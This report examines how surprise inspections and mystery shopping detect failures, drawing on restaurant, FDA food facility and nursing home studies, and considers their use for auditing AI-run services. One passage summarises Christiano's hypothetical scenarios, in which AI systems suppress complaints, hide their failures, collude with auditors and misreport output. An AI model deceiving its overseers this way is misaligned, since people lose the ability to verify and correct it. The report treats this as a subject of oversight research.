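# Unannounced Inspections and Mystery Shopping: What Direct Human Observation Detects, What It Costs, and Whether It Can Audit AI-Run Services

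## What inspectors and mystery shoppers can observe

Anyone responsible for the quality of a service, such as a ministry, a regulator or a restaurant chain's head office, can read the provider's reports or send a person to look. The most familiar way of looking is an inspection, in which an official visits a kitchen, factory or care home and checks whether it meets the rules. In mystery shopping, a trained person poses as an ordinary customer and notes what happens. Both methods were developed for services delivered by people. Part of the current interest in them comes from AI-run services, in which an AI system makes decisions about customers or talks with them.

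### Announced, unannounced and covert visits

The forms of observation differ in how much the provider knows. The provider knows the date of an announced inspection in advance. In an unannounced inspection, the official gives no notice but shows identification at the door, so staff know from then on that they are being inspected. A mystery shopper poses as a customer, and if the visit goes well, staff do not find out during it that they are being tested.

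The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on labour inspection in 1947, and 145 countries had ratified it by May 2016. Article 12, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (1947), lets inspectors with credentials enter any workplace liable to inspection at any hour without notice and demand its books and registers. The treaty, *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947), then requires inspectors to tell the employer they are there unless they think doing so would harm their work, in which case they observe covertly for a while. European Union law on food and farm checks also makes unannounced visits the norm, and *Official Controls and Other Official Activities in Member States* (2017), part of that law, requires authorities to have procedures that give their staff access to operators' premises and the documents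 kept there.

An inspector's strength is being able to open the cold store, read the maintenance log and talk to staff. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) describes how inspection teams in US nursing homes tour the building, select residents for in-depth interviews and then investigate particular areas of care. But once inspectors show their credentials, everyone in the building knows who is watching. It is too late by then to fix a missing fire door or a blank month in a log, but staff can immediately wash their hands more carefully and be more courteous.

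A mystery shopper, unlike an inspector, sees how staff treat a customer when they believe no official is present, but cannot walk into the storeroom or ask for the log. The European Banking Authority's report on mystery shopping, EBA (2021), describes it as undercover research in which trained people experience a product as customers do and report back in detail. Many of the national supervisors in that report limit their shopping to the stage before a customer signs a contract, so they learn what a bank tells someone asking about a mortgage but not how it treats that person if they later fall behind on payments.

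### Detection as a chain of probabilities

For an observer to catch a failure, four things have to happen. The observer visits the site, the failure is present during the visit, the observer notices it, and the observer records it. The detection rate, meaning the share of existing failures that observers find, is the product of the four probabilities:

detection rate = P(visit) × P(present, given a visit) × P(noticed, given present) × P(recorded, given noticed)

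In a hypothetical city, 200 of the 1,000 restaurant kitchens regularly store food too warm. Inspectors visit half of all kitchens each year without targeting the worse ones, so a failing kitchen has a 0.5 chance of a visit. Its fridge is too warm during 80 percent of visits. Inspectors notice a warm fridge 70 percent of the time and record 90 percent of the problems they notice. Each of these rates is at least 50 percent, but their product is only 0.252, so inspectors record about 50 of the 200 failing kitchens and fail to record about 150.

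| Invented example | Visit | Present | Noticed | Recorded | Detection rate | Failing kitchens found, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise visit, good view | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.2% | 50 |
| Advance notice, good view | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 12.6% | 25 |
| Surprise visit, poor view | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 12.6% | 25 |
| Advance notice, poor view | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 6.3% | 13 |

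Advance notice lowers the probability that the failure is present, because some kitchens fix the fridge just for the day, which is known as window-dressing. A poor view, for instance through a video call or in a rushed visit, lowers the probability that the inspector notices a fridge that is still warm. In the table, each halves the number of failures found, so a regulator looking only at the total could not tell which was the cause. The difference matters because unannounced visits prevent window-dressing but don't help inspectors notice more, which takes more time, better instruments or better training.

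During the COVID-19 pandemic, health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, began checking kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video calls scheduled in advance. This gave the kitchens notice and the inspectors a worse view. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, separated these two effects by tracking five violations that inspectors check by a test in either format. On the calls, staff had to hold a thermometer to the food or dip a test strip in the cleaning solution. A bad thermometer reading is still visible on camera, so when detections of these five violations fell sharply, the likely reason was that kitchens had fixed problems shortly before the call.

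Inspectors can also notice more violations when conditions in the kitchens have not changed. In a 2014 study that Makofske cites, Jin and Lee found that the number of violations detected by Florida food inspectors rose 11 percent immediately after they received handheld devices reminding them of possible violations. The restaurants are unlikely to have become dirtier at the same time. What inspectors record also depends partly on their judgement. The ILO treaty lets them give warnings and advice instead of starting proceedings, so some problems they notice may never appear in the statistics.

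*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes outside reviews of AI developers' internal systems and practices. It raises the same concern about preparation, warning that a predictable schedule would give a developer time to curate documents or influence how staff behave. Its options include unannounced spot checks at random times, by analogy with nuclear, drug and food inspection.

### Visits that find a failure, and failures found

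In the first row of the table, inspectors make 500 visits and record a failure in 50 of them, or 10 percent. The detection rate is 25 percent, and the true share of failing kitchens is 20 percent. People easily confuse these figures, and published statistics usually include enough information to calculate only the first. The ILO treaty, for example, requires an annual report with the number of workplaces liable to inspection, the number of visits and the number of violations. Readers can use these to calculate coverage and violations per visit, but not the detection rate, because that also requires the number of violations nobody saw.

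The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the invented city cuts its visits from 500 to 100 but sends them to the kitchens that look riskiest, 60 of which are failing. With the other probabilities unchanged, inspectors record about 30 failures. The share of visits that result in a recorded failure triples to 30 percent, while the detection rate falls from 25 to 15 percent.

The first measure rose sharply in New York City, where inspectors look for illegal conversions, dwellings that owners have divided into smaller units at severe risk of fire. When inspectors followed up the complaints that seemed most dire, they found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate 13 percent of the time. After the city's analysts linked municipal databases to predict where violations were likely, the figure passed 70 percent. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*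 (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) cites this as a five-fold improvement in inspection effectiveness, which is correct per visit. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the city's dangerous buildings the inspectors found. To find that out, someone would have to inspect addresses the model ranked low.

Che and colleagues also analyse why such blind spots persist. In their model, conditions switch at random between high and low risk, and inspectors get evidence only where they look. If they stop looking because things seem safe, their estimate of the risk can only drift back towards the long-run average, and they will not see conditions worsen. Inspectors who use past findings only to decide where a visit is worthwhile today do no better in the long run than inspectors who ignore the data. The best policy is to keep up some monitoring even where recent evidence is reassuring. The model is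 stylised and uses no data from New York, but the mechanism requires little more than changing conditions and inspectors who cannot be everywhere.

Estimating the detection rate therefore requires an independent check, such as a second inspection. Suppose a second team visits the same 500 kitchens the next day, without seeing the first team's notes, and finds 40 fridges that must also have been too warm the day before. If the first team reported 25 of them, it recorded roughly 63 percent of the failures in the kitchens it visited. This estimate covers only noticing and recording, and it excludes the other 500 kitchens, which neither team entered. It will be too high if both teams overlook the same hard-to-see problems.

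Another kind of check is to measure a site when the provider thinks nobody is measuring. US rules allow some air-pollution monitors to run only every sixth day, on a known schedule. In a 2021 study that Makofske summarises, Zou used satellite measurements to compare days when the monitors were on with days when they were off, and found that pollution near them was 1.6 percent lower on the days they ran. The monitors alone could not have detected this small gap, because they recorded nothing on the other days.

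### Learning about quality and deterring violations

Regulators visit a site to find out how good it is and to deter violations. Deterrence works even at sites the inspector never enters, because their operators believe they could be penalized for a violation. In the standard economic account, which Makofske follows, an operator weighs the cost of complying against the penalty multiplied by the perceived chance of detection. With a fine of $2,000 and the 25.2 percent detection rate from the invented city, a warm fridge has an expected cost of $504 a year, so a kitchen that could fix it for $400 will do so. If the detection rate were half as high, the expected cost would be $252, and the same kitchen would not fix the fridge.

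Deterrence makes counts of violations hard to interpret. Better inspectors find a larger share of the failures that exist (the detection effect), while operators who notice the change commit fewer (the deterrence effect). If training raises the chance of noticing a warm fridge from 70 to 90 percent, and the number of kitchens with one falls in response from 200 to 155, inspectors will still record about 140, even though 45 fewer kitchens have the problem.

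The two purposes also call for different timetables. A visit soon after the last one adds little information, so for learning it makes sense to space visits evenly. But an evenly spaced timetable tells the firm when it can relax. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out the best policy for a firm whose quality changes over time and which cares about its reputation. If the regulator mainly wants information, visits should come at fixed dates. If it mainly wants effort from the firm, they should come at random, with the same probability each week however long ago the last visit was. When both matter, the regulator should leave each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then visit some firms as soon as that period ends and the rest at random times. The paper gives restaurants as an example of random visits and aircraft, some of which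 get a check every 400 to 600 flight hours, as an example of scheduled ones. Its model assumes that inspections reveal quality perfectly, so it leaves out the problems of noticing and recording.

Gandhi and colleagues estimated the trade-off between saving lives and gathering information about quality in US nursing home inspections, using a model fitted to staffing, inspection and mortality data. Making the timing fully unpredictable, with no extra visits, would raise the number of lives that inspections save by 10 percent and leave regulators with only 2.7 percent less information about quality in an average week. Perfectly regular dates would save 12.9 percent fewer lives and add less than 1 percent to the information.

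### Why not rely on the provider's records?

Reported data can cover every site on every day, while an inspector may come once a year, and they cost the regulator little. But providers supply the data, and a provider that will suffer from a bad figure has a reason to make it look better. Even an honest provider records only what the form requires, which would not include a bank clerk leaving out a sentence about fees. The EBA says the point of mystery shopping is that supervisors can assess a concrete situation instead of relying on firms' documents, on-site interviews or surveys. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) makes a similar case for labour inspection, whose visits give the authorities information they could not get otherwise, including about abuses that no existing law covers.

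Inspections can combine direct observation with reported data. An inspector who reads temperature logs during a visit is still using reported data, but can also check the log against the thermometer. Records also vary in reliability. Gandhi and colleagues used daily staffing figures submitted by nursing homes because these come from auditable payroll records and researchers consider them more reliable than ordinary self-reports.

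Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has described how people could lose independent evidence of what AI systems are doing. In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to pursue than the things people care about. Automated law enforcement, for example, might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. A 2021 sequel, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, describes an AI-run factory that colludes with the auditors who value its output, so that it reports an excellent quarter but earns no revenue. People respond sensibly by auditing the auditors and installing many more cameras, which works for a time. Later, machines also build the sensors and communication lines. Humans can still visit the factory and take it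 apart, but they find masses of components whose purpose they cannot work out, and only another AI system can tell them whether the factory makes widgets or weapons. They have almost no chance of noticing the failure, even when it is in front of them. The story is a scenario, darker than what Christiano expected, and is not evidence about any existing system. But a much milder version of the problem already exists when an AI-run service keeps the only log of its own conversations, because its operator will judge it by a record that it wrote itself.

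## Restaurants and food factories: what surprise adds

Restaurant kitchens provide some of the clearest measurements of what surprise adds to an inspection. Health departments visit them often, check for the same violations each time and publish the results, so researchers can compare expected visits with unexpected ones. At food factories and farms, especially abroad, the bigger problem is that inspectors rarely visit.

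### Restaurants that share a building

Los Angeles County inspects restaurants and food shops one to three times a year without notice. Many of these businesses share premises, such as a hotel or a food court, and inspectors often check several on the same day to save a trip. Staff at the businesses inspected later may well know that an inspector is coming. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used these same-day visits to measure how much difference a little warning makes.

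The county's data cover 190,163 inspections between October 2015 and March 2018. Makofske kept only establishments that had been inspected at least once on a day when inspectors checked nowhere else in the building and at least once on a day when they checked several businesses there. That left 1,913 establishments and 9,545 inspections. The study compares each establishment only with its own results on other days, so the estimate can't come from worse-run places more often being the only business inspected in their building that day.

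Inspectors found an average of 3.59 violations per place when they checked several places in a building. When they checked only one, they found 7.75 percent more violations, and 16.3 percent more of the most severe kind, which the county calls major critical violations. Major critical violations are uncommon, so the 16.3 percent increase amounts to roughly one extra for every 36 inspections.

The mix of single and shared visits seems to come mostly from the county's timetable. A sushi restaurant counts as high-risk and gets more inspections than a drugstore selling packaged food, so an inspector sometimes has reason to visit one and not its neighbour. About two-thirds of the buildings in the study housed businesses in different risk categories. If inspectors had instead used single visits to recheck places that had just done badly, a similar gap would appear without any window-dressing, but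 the result also held when Makofske accounted for each establishment's previous score.

The true effect of warning is probably larger than 7.75 percent, because the county recorded the date of each inspection but not the time. On a day with several inspections, the first kitchen gets no warning, but the study has to count its inspection as expected, like the others. If inspectors always checked two businesses on such days, half of the inspections counted as expected would be surprises, and the measured gap would be half the real one. Correcting for this would raise the estimate to about 17 percent, or to about 12 percent if inspectors always checked three.

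Las Vegas does record starting times. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants in shared premises, many of them casinos, hotels and shopping malls. The same restaurant received 21 percent more demerits (penalty points) and 31 percent more critical violations when the inspector began a visit there than when the inspector reached it later in the visit. These figures are larger than those from the Los Angeles study, as expected, but the two places have different health codes, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much that study understates the effect.

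The Las Vegas restaurants had only as much warning as it took to inspect their neighbours, which was enough time to fix some problems but not others. Makofske found no clear difference for imminent health hazards, which force a restaurant to close at once. These are rare, and staff often can't fix them in a few hours. As one remedy, the study suggests sending a team to inspect several restaurants in a building at the same time.

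### Tired inspectors

Fatigue could produce a similar pattern, because an inspector may look less carefully at the third kitchen of the day than at the first. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, tested this on thousands of food safety inspections. Inspectors cited 3.15 percent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. If that compounds, a kitchen inspected fifth gets about 12 percent fewer citations than if it had been inspected first. Inspectors also cited 5.07 percent fewer violations when a visit risked keeping them past the end of their usual working day.

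Each violation an inspector cited at one establishment also raised the number cited at the next, unrelated establishment by 1.51 percent. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen affects an inspector's mood and lowers their expectations of restaurants in general. Inspectors became stricter after visiting a place that had got worse since its last inspection, but not more lenient after one that had improved.

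Those figures come from a working paper. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if a bad kitchen influenced the next inspection twice as strongly and the daily schedule had no effect. This assumes that the extra citations after a bad kitchen are real violations that inspectors would otherwise have missed. If some only reflect harsher marking, the gain is smaller. The estimate is still in the same range as the effect of surprise in Los Angeles, and a health department could get part of the gain by rearranging its inspectors' days.

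Fatigue doesn't explain the Las Vegas result well. Makofske controlled for the hour of each inspection and the inspector, and the extra violations were mostly ones that a kitchen can fix quickly, whereas a tired inspector should also overlook problems that take weeks to repair. The Los Angeles study had no data on starting times, so fatigue may explain some of its 7.75 percent. That figure is a lower bound on the effect of warning only if inspectors were equally thorough on both kinds of day.

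### When surprise stopped and started again

Kitchens in Los Angeles and Las Vegas had at most a few hours' warning of an inspection, and they had always worked under the same rules. In May 2020, Maricopa County began inspecting some food businesses by video, by appointment, while inspectors kept visiting most others unannounced. Makofske could therefore compare 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not, before, during and after the change.

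The effect of notice appears in the five test-based violations, which inspectors can check about as well by video as in person. Three concern the temperatures for keeping food hot, keeping it cold and cooling it down. The fourth covers cooling methods and equipment, and the fifth covers whether kitchens sanitise surfaces that touch food.

Before the switch, surprise visits found 0.27 of these violations per inspection in the affected kitchens. The calls found 53 percent fewer, after adjusting for results at other kitchens in the same two-week periods. When surprise visits resumed, the count returned to about its old level.

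The better results on video calls do not seem to come from learning, the more charitable explanation and the one the county had hoped for. The person in charge may learn something by calibrating the thermometer and opening the containers during a call, but kitchens that had learned better habits should have kept them when inspectors came back, and they did not. Learning should also appear only after the first call, but kitchens showed nearly the whole improvement during it. They also seem to have known they would do well. Maricopa lets each business decide just before an inspection whether to receive a public letter grade, and businesses opted in 6.6 percent more often when the inspection was by video.

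Makofske then counted violations of every kind and found 39 percent fewer on the calls than on surprise visits before the pandemic. Kitchens prepared for the appointment and the camera missed things, which lowered the count, but standards may also have slipped between calls, which would have raised it. The count from the next surprise visit is easier to interpret. Inspectors could see as much as they had before the pandemic, and kitchens had no appointment to prepare for, so a higher count than on those earlier visits would mean that more was wrong.

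| All violations, Maricopa County | Change from old level | Violations per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise visits before the switch | – | 0.66 |
| Scheduled video inspections | −39% | about 0.41 |
| First surprise visit afterwards | +25% | about 0.83 |

The 25 percent rise is strong evidence of deterrence. Kitchens that expected an appointment appear to have let their standards fall, and the county had not publicly announced that surprise visits would return. Weighted by severity, the rise was 14.5 percent, so some of the extra violations were minor. In kitchens that had two surprise visits in a row, the weighted count was roughly back to its old level by the second. Across all the later surprise visits, the five test-based violations also stayed close to their previous level, which suggests that kitchens had relaxed mainly about things that a camera shows poorly.

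Kitchens with perfect scores in 2018 hardly changed when surprise visits stopped. In the higher-risk classes, kitchens with seriously bad results that year had weighted counts up to 46 percent above their earlier average when inspectors returned. Makofske therefore proposes giving a higher-risk kitchen an extra inspection in the year after a bad result, and taking the staff time from lower-risk kitchens with two clean inspections in a row. Maricopa had enough clean lower-risk kitchens to do this. In 2018, 2,785 of them had clean records all year, while higher-risk kitchens crossed the proposed threshold 2,510 times. A lower-risk kitchen normally gets two inspections a year, so it would still have some chance of a surprise visit after losing one.

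### Announced visits as lessons

Some health departments have deliberately announced inspections in advance. In June 2002, Minneapolis began alternating announced and unannounced restaurant inspections, hoping that managers who had set aside time for the visit would learn to control their kitchens' particular hazards. Each announced visit began with a long interview, followed by an ordinary tour of the premises. In *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program*, Reske, Jenkins and colleagues analysed 1,314 inspections from the year before the change and the 14 months after it.

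A low count of problems during an announced visit could mean better hygiene or just better preparation, so inspectors' findings at the next unannounced visit are more useful evidence. The table shows how often they cited five kinds of problem in restaurants that had an announced visit.

| Problem cited | Surprise visits before | Announced visits | Surprise visits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises not clean | 51% | 12% | 40% |
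| Food-contact surfaces not clean | 32% | 25% | 40% |
| Cold food not stored properly | 24% | 29% | 24% |
| Risk of cross-contamination | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Manager lacks food safety knowledge | 43% | 46% | 30% |

Inspectors recorded almost no dirty premises during announced visits, but the counts largely returned to their earlier level afterwards. Restaurants seem to have cleaned up for the day, although Reske and colleagues attribute the low counts to inspectors concentrating on education instead of enforcement. Either way, the announced visits poorly reflected the restaurants' normal condition. The smaller lasting fall, from 51 to 40 percent, is not clearly due to the programme, because restaurants that had no announced visit also became cleaner.

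The drop in citations for cross-contamination, the spread of germs from one food to another, is better evidence for the programme. These citations kept falling after the announced visit and did not change significantly in the other restaurants. Staff had no notice of the later inspection, so preparation is unlikely to explain the drop. Managers' knowledge also improved, but an inspector had recently told them what they should know, and they could remember it without changing how the kitchen worked. Cold storage did not improve, and the apparent worsening of food-contact surfaces may be due to chance.

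Minneapolis did not choose the restaurants at random. Those that received an announced visit were larger, and inspectors had been citing several problems more often there than elsewhere. Places with unusually bad results tend to do better the next time even if nobody intervenes. Complaints of foodborne illness also rose after the announced visits, from 14.6 to 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months. Reske and colleagues point out that large restaurants attract more complaints and that managers may have encouraged customers to report illness. Their size doesn't easily explain a rise within the same group, though, and there were too few confirmed outbreaks to show whether more people had fallen ill.

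In a 2010 pilot, Salt Lake Valley's health department avoided the selection problem by assigning restaurants at random to announced inspections or the usual surprise ones, which made it unlikely that the two groups started with different kinds of restaurant. In the announced group, the odds of a personal hygiene violation fell by 89 percent and the odds of an equipment cleanliness violation by 81 percent. If half the kitchens had a hygiene violation beforehand, an 89 percent fall in the odds would leave about one in ten with one. The surprise-inspection group showed no significant change. But staff who know the date can scrub the equipment that morning, so only later surprise visits could show whether hygiene had improved on ordinary days.

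Minneapolis provides some evidence of that kind, and the improvement in cross-contamination may well have been real. But the notice may not have caused it, because managers also got a long interview. A health department could schedule such interviews and still keep all its inspections unannounced. A Danish hospital trial, covered later, tests the effect of notice more directly.

### How few factories get a visit

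Local health departments inspect restaurants, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for the safety of nearly 80 percent of the country's food supply, including most of what comes from factories and abroad. According to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the FDA had 432 investigators in July 2024 to inspect about 75,000 food facilities in the United States and 125,000 abroad. Only 20 investigators specialised in foreign inspections. Nearly a quarter of the 432 could already retire, and training a replacement takes about two years.

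A 2011 law requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least once every three years and lower-risk ones at least once every five. The FDA missed these targets every year from fiscal 2018 to 2023. In fiscal 2019, it did not inspect about 7 percent of the high-risk facilities that were due. After the pandemic began, that share rose to 40 percent and then 49 percent. In fiscal 2021, the FDA also missed nearly 74 percent of the lower-risk facilities that were due.

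Foreign coverage is far thinner. The FDA interprets the law as requiring 19,200 foreign food inspections a year, but in its best year, fiscal 2019, it carried out 1,727, or 9 percent. At the 2018 to 2023 average of 917 a year, investigators would need about 136 years to visit every registered foreign site once. FDA officials call the target unrealistic. In 2023 the agency estimated that the best number was 4,695 a year, but officials told GAO that they lacked the staff for that too and did not use the figure in planning. At an average of $38,700 each, 4,695 foreign inspections would cost about $182 million a year.

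During the pandemic, the FDA assessed some facilities remotely by reviewing records and watching live or recorded video. From fiscal 2020 to 2023 it completed 96 of these assessments at domestic facilities and 219 at foreign ones. The assessments do not count towards its inspection targets. It plans to keep using them in a limited way, for example to check that a company has corrected a problem investigators have already seen.

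Reviewing records has limits, because a company can invent them. In 2023, an FDA investigator spent three days at a Chinese factory making soy protein powder for shakes and other drinks. The investigator discovered that the factory's test results, which showed no salmonella or *E. coli* in the powder, were fake. Someone reviewing only the paperwork might have seen clean results. ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the inspection report, also described live insects in the production workshop and managers who blocked the investigator from a packaging room.

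### The cost of arriving without notice

The FDA gives US factories no warning of a routine inspection, but it usually notifies foreign ones. FDA officials told GAO that notice makes it more likely that a distant site will be operating when investigators arrive. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections that the FDA counted towards its targets were only attempts, in which investigators found, for instance, that the site was idle or had gone out of business. Abroad, the share was below 2 percent.

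Suppose the FDA stopped giving notice abroad and lost a third of its trips this way, and that a failed trip cost as much as a successful one. It would complete two-thirds as many inspections for the same money, so each would have to find 50 percent more violations to keep the total level. Surprise visits in Maricopa easily exceeded that for the five test-based violations. Inspectors there found 53 percent fewer with notice, so surprise visits found about twice as many. The gains in Los Angeles and Las Vegas were smaller, but kitchens there had far less warning than a foreign factory gets. This calculation also leaves out deterrence, which would favour surprise.

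Failed trips are partly avoidable. By June 2026 the FDA had introduced procedures for confirming that a domestic site is open before an unannounced visit, and had improved the facility list it uses for scheduling, according to the recommendations page of GAO's *Food Safety* (2025). Investigators have to check carefully, since a phone call to the factory could alert it to the visit.

In May 2025, the FDA promised more unannounced inspections of foreign factories producing food and medical products, building on a pilot in India and China. It said that foreign firms had often had weeks to prepare, and that it had still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as in domestic inspections. Notice may still have helped firms hide problems. The comparison covers drugs and other products as well as food, and for food at least, the FDA prioritizes higher-risk foreign sites, which could raise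 the rate. Inspectors could also find deficiencies on many visits and still miss most of those that exist, especially when visits are so rare.

Foreign food inspections fell instead. By the end of July 2025, the FDA had carried out nearly 30 percent fewer than in similar periods of the previous two years, according to ProPublica's analysis of public records. Those records appear with a delay, but domestic inspections in the same database had continued almost uninterrupted. ProPublica reported that 65 percent of the staff in the divisions coordinating travel and budgets had left or lost their jobs, so investigators had to book flights and arrange visas themselves. Several current and former staff members called the plan for more surprise visits impractical, because such trips require the same arrangements in less time.

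The FDA conducted 1,140 foreign food inspections in all of fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, several months before the cuts. Perrone (2026), in *‘The agency just can’t achieve what is required’*, reported that this was 17 percent below the previous year and nearly 35 percent below 2019. That is less than 1 percent of the foreign facilities that GAO counted. The FDA (2026) reported more than 17,000 inspections that year across all the products it regulates, and acknowledged that travel demands and traditional ways of inspecting can limit how many it conducts.

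In the summer of 2026, iceberg lettuce from Taylor Farms was associated with an outbreak of *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea. Almost 13,000 people fell ill, 560 went to hospital and two died, according to Beach (2026), in *FDA announces plan to address Cyclospora on fresh produce*. FDA inspectors reached the company's site in Guanajuato, Mexico, about a month after the July recall, having last been there in 2019. An earlier visit might not have prevented the outbreak. The FDA is confident that the farm was the source, but it had to retract a faulty positive test on lettuce sampled at the border, and Mexican authorities said they had found no contamination at the site. Such long gaps between visits were not unusual, as US inspectors had visited fewer than one in ten major overseas produce exporters since 2009, according to Vohnoutka (2026), in *Summer’s Produce Outbreaks Expose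 Gaps In FDA Oversight Of Imported Food*.

The FDA has started a working group on how many foreign inspections it needs, and is trying to carry out more inspections with its current staff. One pilot programme uses one-day inspections. These could raise coverage, but Perrone quotes former officials who say they can't replace traditional inspections, which can take a week or more to document serious problems.

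## US nursing homes: predictable timing and missed deficiencies

State agencies inspect the 14,700 nursing homes in the United States on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes. Homes submit payroll records for every day of the year, so researchers can see how staffing changes between visits. Federal inspectors also return to some homes to check what the state inspectors missed.

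Federal law requires an unannounced inspection of each home at least every 15 months, and an average interval of no more than 12 months across each state. A team of up to five inspectors, including at least one registered nurse, spends an average of 4.9 days at the home. The team follows a manual of almost 900 pages and can cite more than 200 kinds of violation, which CMS calls deficiencies. Gandhi and colleagues report an average of 5.5 deficiencies per inspection between 2013 and 2019. The home must submit a plan for correcting each one, and inspectors may return up to three times to check that it has made the corrections.

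*A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 93 percent of deficiencies in the latest round of inspections could have harmed residents but had not. Examples include expired medicines and slow answers to call bells. About 5 percent had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. In one of these cases, staff left a bed rail down and a resident fell out and broke a thigh bone.

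### Effort rises and falls with the risk of a visit

Inspectors don't announce their visits to nursing homes, but the homes can make a good guess at the timing because 74 percent of inspections happen between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The probability of an inspection in a given week, if none has happened since the last, stays close to zero for about 35 weeks and then rises sharply. The Los Angeles restaurants in shared buildings had at most a few hours' warning, whereas a nursing home knows for months after each inspection that another routine visit is unlikely.

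To find out how homes use this knowledge, Gandhi and colleagues built a weekly index of effort using factor analysis, which estimates the common factor behind several imperfect measures. Six of the nine measures are hours worked per resident, such as registered nurses' hours and weekend hours. The other three are the use of contract workers, the share of residents who are not physically restrained, and the share who are not given antipsychotic drugs. Total staff hours have the most influence on the index. One unit of the index is the standard deviation of a home's own effort in the quiet middle of the cycle, which is about the size of an ordinary week-to-week fluctuation.

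Effort jumps during the inspection, then declines over the next 20 weeks or so but stays somewhat raised while inspectors may still return to check corrections. It is lowest in the middle of the cycle and climbs again as the next inspection approaches. Homes in states with shorter cycles increase their effort sooner, which suggests they are responding to the risk of inspection rather than to something else that changes over the year.

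Residents are also slightly more likely to die when effort is low. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with about two fewer deaths per 1,000 residents over four weeks, a fall of 5.4 percent, though effort varies much less than that between inspections. Nearly all of the effect comes from people in the first 90 days of a stay, many of whom are recovering from hospital treatment. The pattern looks similar over a year of follow-up, so the extra effort seems to do more than delay deaths by a few weeks.

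Homes could produce this pattern without better care if they admitted healthier people before an inspection. Gandhi and colleagues tested this by predicting each resident's survival from information recorded before admission, such as age and diagnoses. The average prediction barely changed over the inspection cycle, so healthier admissions are unlikely to explain the pattern. The link between effort and survival is still a correlation, because nobody varied effort at random.

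### Do homes know the date?

Patient advocates have repeatedly reported that homes bring in staff and supplies before an inspection. If homes were learning the exact dates, a less regular timetable would do little good. Published records can make it look as if homes had advance notice, because they give only the day an inspection ended. Inspections last about five days, so extra staff called in on the first day seem to have arrived several days before the inspection.

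Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a freedom of information request. Staffing rose sharply once inspectors arrived but not in the days before. Homes also had slightly more deficiencies when inspectors came earlier in the cycle than usual, as expected if the visit surprised them. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, are more cautious. CMS told them the recorded start dates are unreliable, and they note that homes often set staff rosters in advance, so extra staff on the first day could reflect earlier planning. Leaks may therefore happen at some homes, but the staffing data give little sign that they are common.

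Homes' behavior during an inspection is clearer. On the busiest day, nurses at a typical home work 10.2 more hours in total than usual, and nursing assistants 6.6 more. Admissions fall by 9 percent. Temporary discharges rise by 4 percent, mostly because homes send residents to hospital and take them back within two weeks. Both changes leave more staff for each remaining resident. The day after the inspection, staffing returns to its usual level or slightly below. The jump during inspections is much larger than the gradual changes between them.

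Inspectors therefore see better staffing than residents usually get. Their ratings can still be useful for comparing homes if most homes improve by similar amounts for inspections. To test this, Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a poorly rated one. Distance influences which home people enter but should otherwise have little connection with their health. Going to a home with an above-average inspection rating reduced the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent. But ratings explained only 10.3 percent of the variation in homes' effects on mortality, and they predicted survival better among homes that added fewer staff for the inspection.

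### Random timing, in a model

The changes in staffing and survival come from records of real homes. No state has tried random timing, so Gandhi and colleagues estimated its effects with a model of how homes behave. Each week in the model, a home weighs the cost of effort against the chance that inspectors will arrive and cite it. How well it does depends on a stock of recent effort:

stock this week = 0.75 × effort this week + 0.25 × stock last week

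The researchers estimated these weights from data on effort and inspection results. Effort made four weeks ago contributes 0.3 percent of today's stock, so a home gains almost nothing from effort made months before an inspection.

Random timing raises average effort because each further increase in inspection risk adds less effort than the last. As an invented example, suppose a home raises its effort by 4 points when the weekly risk is 2 percent and by 12 points when it is 8 percent. With a 2 percent risk every week, the increase averages 4 points. Concentrating the same total risk in the fourth week, with none in the first three, lowers the average to 3 points.

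The table shows the model's results relative to no inspections. Information is the share of the regulator's uncertainty about quality that inspections remove in an average week.

| Timetable | Lives saved a year | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Present timing | 886 | 56.3% |
| Random timing, same number of inspections | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed dates, same number of inspections | 771 | 56.3% |
| Present timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |
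| Present timing, 25% fewer inspections | 661 | 53.7% |
| Random timing, 25% fewer inspections | 735 | 52.8% |

Random timing would increase the number of lives inspections save by 10 percent, about as much as conducting 10 percent more inspections would. The regulator loses little information, partly because nearly half of the variation in quality comes from lasting differences between homes, which a regulator learns over time under any schedule.

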